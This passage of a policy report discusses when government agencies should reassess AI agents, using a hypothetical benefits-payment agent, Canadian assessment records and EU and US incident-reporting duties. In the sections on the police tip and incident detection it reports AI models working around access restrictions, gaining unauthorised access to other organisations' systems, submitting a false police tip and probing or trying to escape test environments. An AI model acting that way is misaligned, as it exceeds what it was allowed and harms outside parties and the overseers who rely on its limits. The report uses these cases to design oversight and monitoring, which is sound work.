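| Identification | Agent has its own account | Letter mentions the agent and gives a human contact | Same | Existing rules (the Directive, IMDA) |
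| Stop | Staff can stop the agent at any time | Agent also pauses when it reaches a limit | Same, with a list of unfinished cases for officers | Existing rules (Government of Canada); proposal for the list |
| Recourse | Officer investigates improper access | Officer redoes the work from the original documents | Same, and searches the log for similar cases | Existing rules (the Directive); proposal for the search |

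## Reassessing after changes and incidents

The payment agent's measures suit the agent as it was when the department rated it. If the agent or anything around it changes, the ratings can become wrong without anyone noticing.

### When Canada requires a new assessment

Besides the two assessments before launch, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to review, approve and update the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

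Departments choose how often to review. The Secretariat suggests shorter intervals when a system handles many cases or affects many clients, when its environment changes quickly, or when it is at Level III or IV. Tying review frequency to the level makes a wrong level harder to correct, because a department has less reason to review a system it has mistakenly placed at Level I.

The Secretariat's list of reasons for an update does not include incidents, so its instructions do not oblige a department to reopen the questionnaire after, for example, a wrongly stopped payment. The Secretariat does suggest basing the schedule on monitoring, so a department that monitors its system well might bring a review forward.

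A department that skips a review may not face much of a penalty either. In their review of the Directive, Bitar and colleagues listed possible consequences for breaking its rules, from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but noted that the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone over the Directive.

### What the portal dates show

The Open Government Portal gives two dates for each published assessment: when the department released the record and when someone last modified it.

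| Assessment | Released | Last modified |
|---|---|---|
| ArriveCAN proof of vaccination | 27 October 2021 | 21 November 2024 |
| Visitor records | 7 October 2022 | 21 February 2025 |
| Privately sponsored refugees | 16 December 2022 | 22 November 2024 |
| International Experience Canada work permits | 7 November 2023 | 22 November 2024 |
| Passport modernization | 25 April 2024 | 2 June 2025 |
| Remote reporting | 13 November 2024 | 2 February 2026 |

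All six records have a later modification date, but some of these changes may not be reassessments. Three of the records, from two institutions, were modified on 21 and 22 November 2024, which looks more like a bulk edit of the portal than three teams finishing their reviews within two days. One of the three is for ArriveCAN. Canada had stopped requiring travellers to prove their vaccination in October 2022, so there was no obvious reason to reassess that tool two years later.

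The other three dates could reflect real revisions, a corrected keyword or a new copy of the same PDF, so it is unclear whether any revision has changed a level. The closest known case is the pair of employment insurance assessments, where the level fell mainly because the questionnaire had changed. However, those were separate assessments of two models.

A researcher could answer the question by comparing old and new copies of each assessment's JSON file, starting with the questionnaire version, the answers and the level. Departments could save researchers this work by adding a sentence to each record saying what changed and whether the change affected the level.

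### Why agents need more than a schedule

A rule that requires reassessment when functionality or scope changes works fairly well for conventional software, which usually does something new only after a developer programs it to. But an agent can start behaving differently after a much smaller change.

Suppose the payment agent's purpose is still to correct old claims. The supplier might replace the agent's model with one that interprets employers' letters differently. An administrator might give the agent's account permission to edit bank details, or a developer might connect the agent to an email tool. A manager might add "close cases promptly" to the agent's instructions, causing it to stop waiting for missing documents. Staff could regard any of these changes as maintenance, and the project description in the AIA would still be accurate.

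Permission to edit bank details would probably add nothing to the payment agent's score in a new AIA, because the agent already has the points for full automation and for connecting to other IT systems. The department would also need to review the agent's action-level tiers, where editing bank details would be a new high-risk action.

### The false police tip

An agent can also cause an incident even if nobody has changed it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency involved.

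The State Department was one of them. Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of the applications.

In another case, Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip suggesting it might have information about a case. Its instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and anything destructive, but not form submissions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report.

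The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, so the police department's safeguards, rather than Anthropic's, limited the harm.

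A tier based on intended use would probably have been low. Trying out example tasks on webpages is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Under the Canadian rules, a similar test in a federal department would probably not have needed an AIA, because it would not have made an administrative decision or been in production. A tier based on permissions would have been higher, since the model could send text to strangers on almost any website. "Submit a form" is too broad to rate as a single action, because it covers both signing up for a newsletter and reporting a murder.

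This is one incident with little harm, and intended use still has some value as a criterion. If the payment agent can reach only the claims and payment systems, its intended use is a good guide to what it might do. An assessor should rely on intended use only as far as technical limits keep the agent to it.

Detection can take even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did). The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026, which the company did not find until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. An organization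 can therefore have an incident in its logs and still miss it if no one searches the right part of them.

In 72 days, or about 51 working days, the payment agent would make about 1,000 wrong payments at the rate of 20 a day assumed earlier. The daily random checks should reveal a recurring mistake much sooner, but checking 40 of 900 cases gives only about a 4% chance of including a particular case. To find a single strange action, the department would need an automatic alert.

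### Triggers for reassessing an agent

The table proposes triggers for reassessing the payment agent. Canada already requires an updated assessment when a system's scope changes, but most of the other triggers are more specific than Canada's rules.

| Trigger | Example | Can software detect it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Supplier replaces the model | Yes, if the supplier reports the version; otherwise only through test cases | Repeat the tests before using it on real claims |
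| New tool or permission | Account gains the right to edit bank details | Yes, by comparing permissions with the approved list | Block it until someone has rated the new action |
| New instructions | Manager adds "close cases promptly" | It can detect the edit but not reliably judge its importance | A person reads the edit, then staff repeat the tests |
| Wider scope | Program adds parental benefits | Partly, through unfamiliar types of claim | Complete a new AIA |
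| Higher volume or limits | Payment ceiling doubles | Yes | Review the scale and severity ratings |
| Change in another system | IT staff keep backups for a week instead of a year | Yes, if someone has listed the backup as a condition of the rating | Review the reversibility rating |
| Action nobody listed | Agent writes to an organization outside the program | Yes, if the system compares each action with the list | Stop the agent and rate the action |
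| Incident or complaint | Claimant receives someone else's letter | Partly; software can count complaints but can't see harm nobody reports | Suspend the permission, then review its tier |

The model trigger is the hardest for a department to control, because the supplier may change the model without telling the department. The department could require advance notice in the contract and run 200 old claims with known answers through the agent every night. If a new model gave wrong answers on 5% of the claims that the old one had got right, about ten results would change.

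Some companies already detect unexpected actions automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects in real time when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such software would not catch a wrong benefit amount, so the benefits office would still need its own payment checks.

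After an incident, the department should restrict the agent before reassessing it. Anthropic turned off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. The benefits office could similarly remove the agent's permission to send letters and have officers write them until someone has reviewed the tier.

### Incident reports from outside the department

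A department may also learn about a problem from an incident elsewhere involving the same model. Several reporting duties could help, but they apply to different organizations and at different times.

| Duty | Who must report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers report serious incidents to national authorities | Usually at most 15 days after becoming aware, and less for deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
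| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| US task force statement | AI companies disclose incidents involving their models | Immediately | Since 9 October 2026, with no stated penalties |

Under the EU Act, serious incidents include serious harm to someone's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The December 2027 date follows from the postponed classification rules, since a provider can't report on a high-risk system before the law treats it as one. An organization that uses a high-risk system will also have to tell the provider about serious incidents.

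In the US statement, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told companies that reporting and correcting incidents was "not optional", according to Curi and colleagues. It did not define an incident. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and that one of its leaders still had to build the reporting system.

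The police tip would clearly have fallen under the US statement if the statement had existed at the time. It would probably not have counted as a serious incident in the EU, since it caused no serious harm. Even if it had, Anthropic notified within nine days of discovery, which would have met a 15-day deadline. The 72 days before discovery would not have counted, because the deadline starts when a company becomes aware of the incident. A deadline that starts then makes companies report incidents faster once they find them, but gives them no reason to look harder for them.

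Under these duties, most reports also go to authorities or to the people affected, not to every organization that uses the model. A department that wants outside incidents to trigger a reassessment should therefore require its supplier to report them to it directly. It would then have to check whether its own agent has the permissions that made the incident possible. For example, if another customer's agent leaked files through a web search, a payment agent without web access might need no change.

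### What frequent reassessment costs

Suppose the payment agent changes 30 times a year, and a full reassessment takes four people about a week, or 150 hours in total. Fully reassessing the agent after every change would take 4,500 hours a year, the work of two or three full-time employees. If each reassessment also needed a peer review, which takes one to three months, the next version would arrive before the reviewers had finished.

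Constant reassessment could also make the agent less safe. Staff might put off a security update to avoid the paperwork, or copy their old answers without checking whether they are still correct. Staff should therefore install urgent security fixes at once and run tests the same day.

But the harm from an outdated tier can far outweigh the staff time that reassessment takes. If a new permission leads the agent to harm one claimant in every 200 cases, and the agent handles 1,000 cases a day, it would harm five people a day, or 1,250 over the 250 working days before an annual review. A nightly comparison of permissions could limit the total to about five.

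The department can avoid most of this work by reassessing only as much as each change requires. If each of the 30 changes needs a two-hour check, five of them need another ten hours each to re-rate an action, and one needs a full 150-hour reassessment, the total is 260 hours a year.

A scheduled review is still necessary because small changes add up and some problems trigger no alert. For example, the program may gradually begin to serve poorer clients, for whom a late payment does more harm.

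The Canadian government faced a similar choice before it began reviewing the Directive every two years instead of every six months. Bitar and colleagues recommended the change because the frequent reviews created policy and operational problems. They also wanted the government's chief information officer to be able to request extra reviews. Two years would be too long for an agent that changes payments, and a full review once a year seems a reasonable minimum. Combining scheduled and requested reviews would still work, though, if an official outside the project team could order an early review and suspend the agent's permissions until the review is finished.
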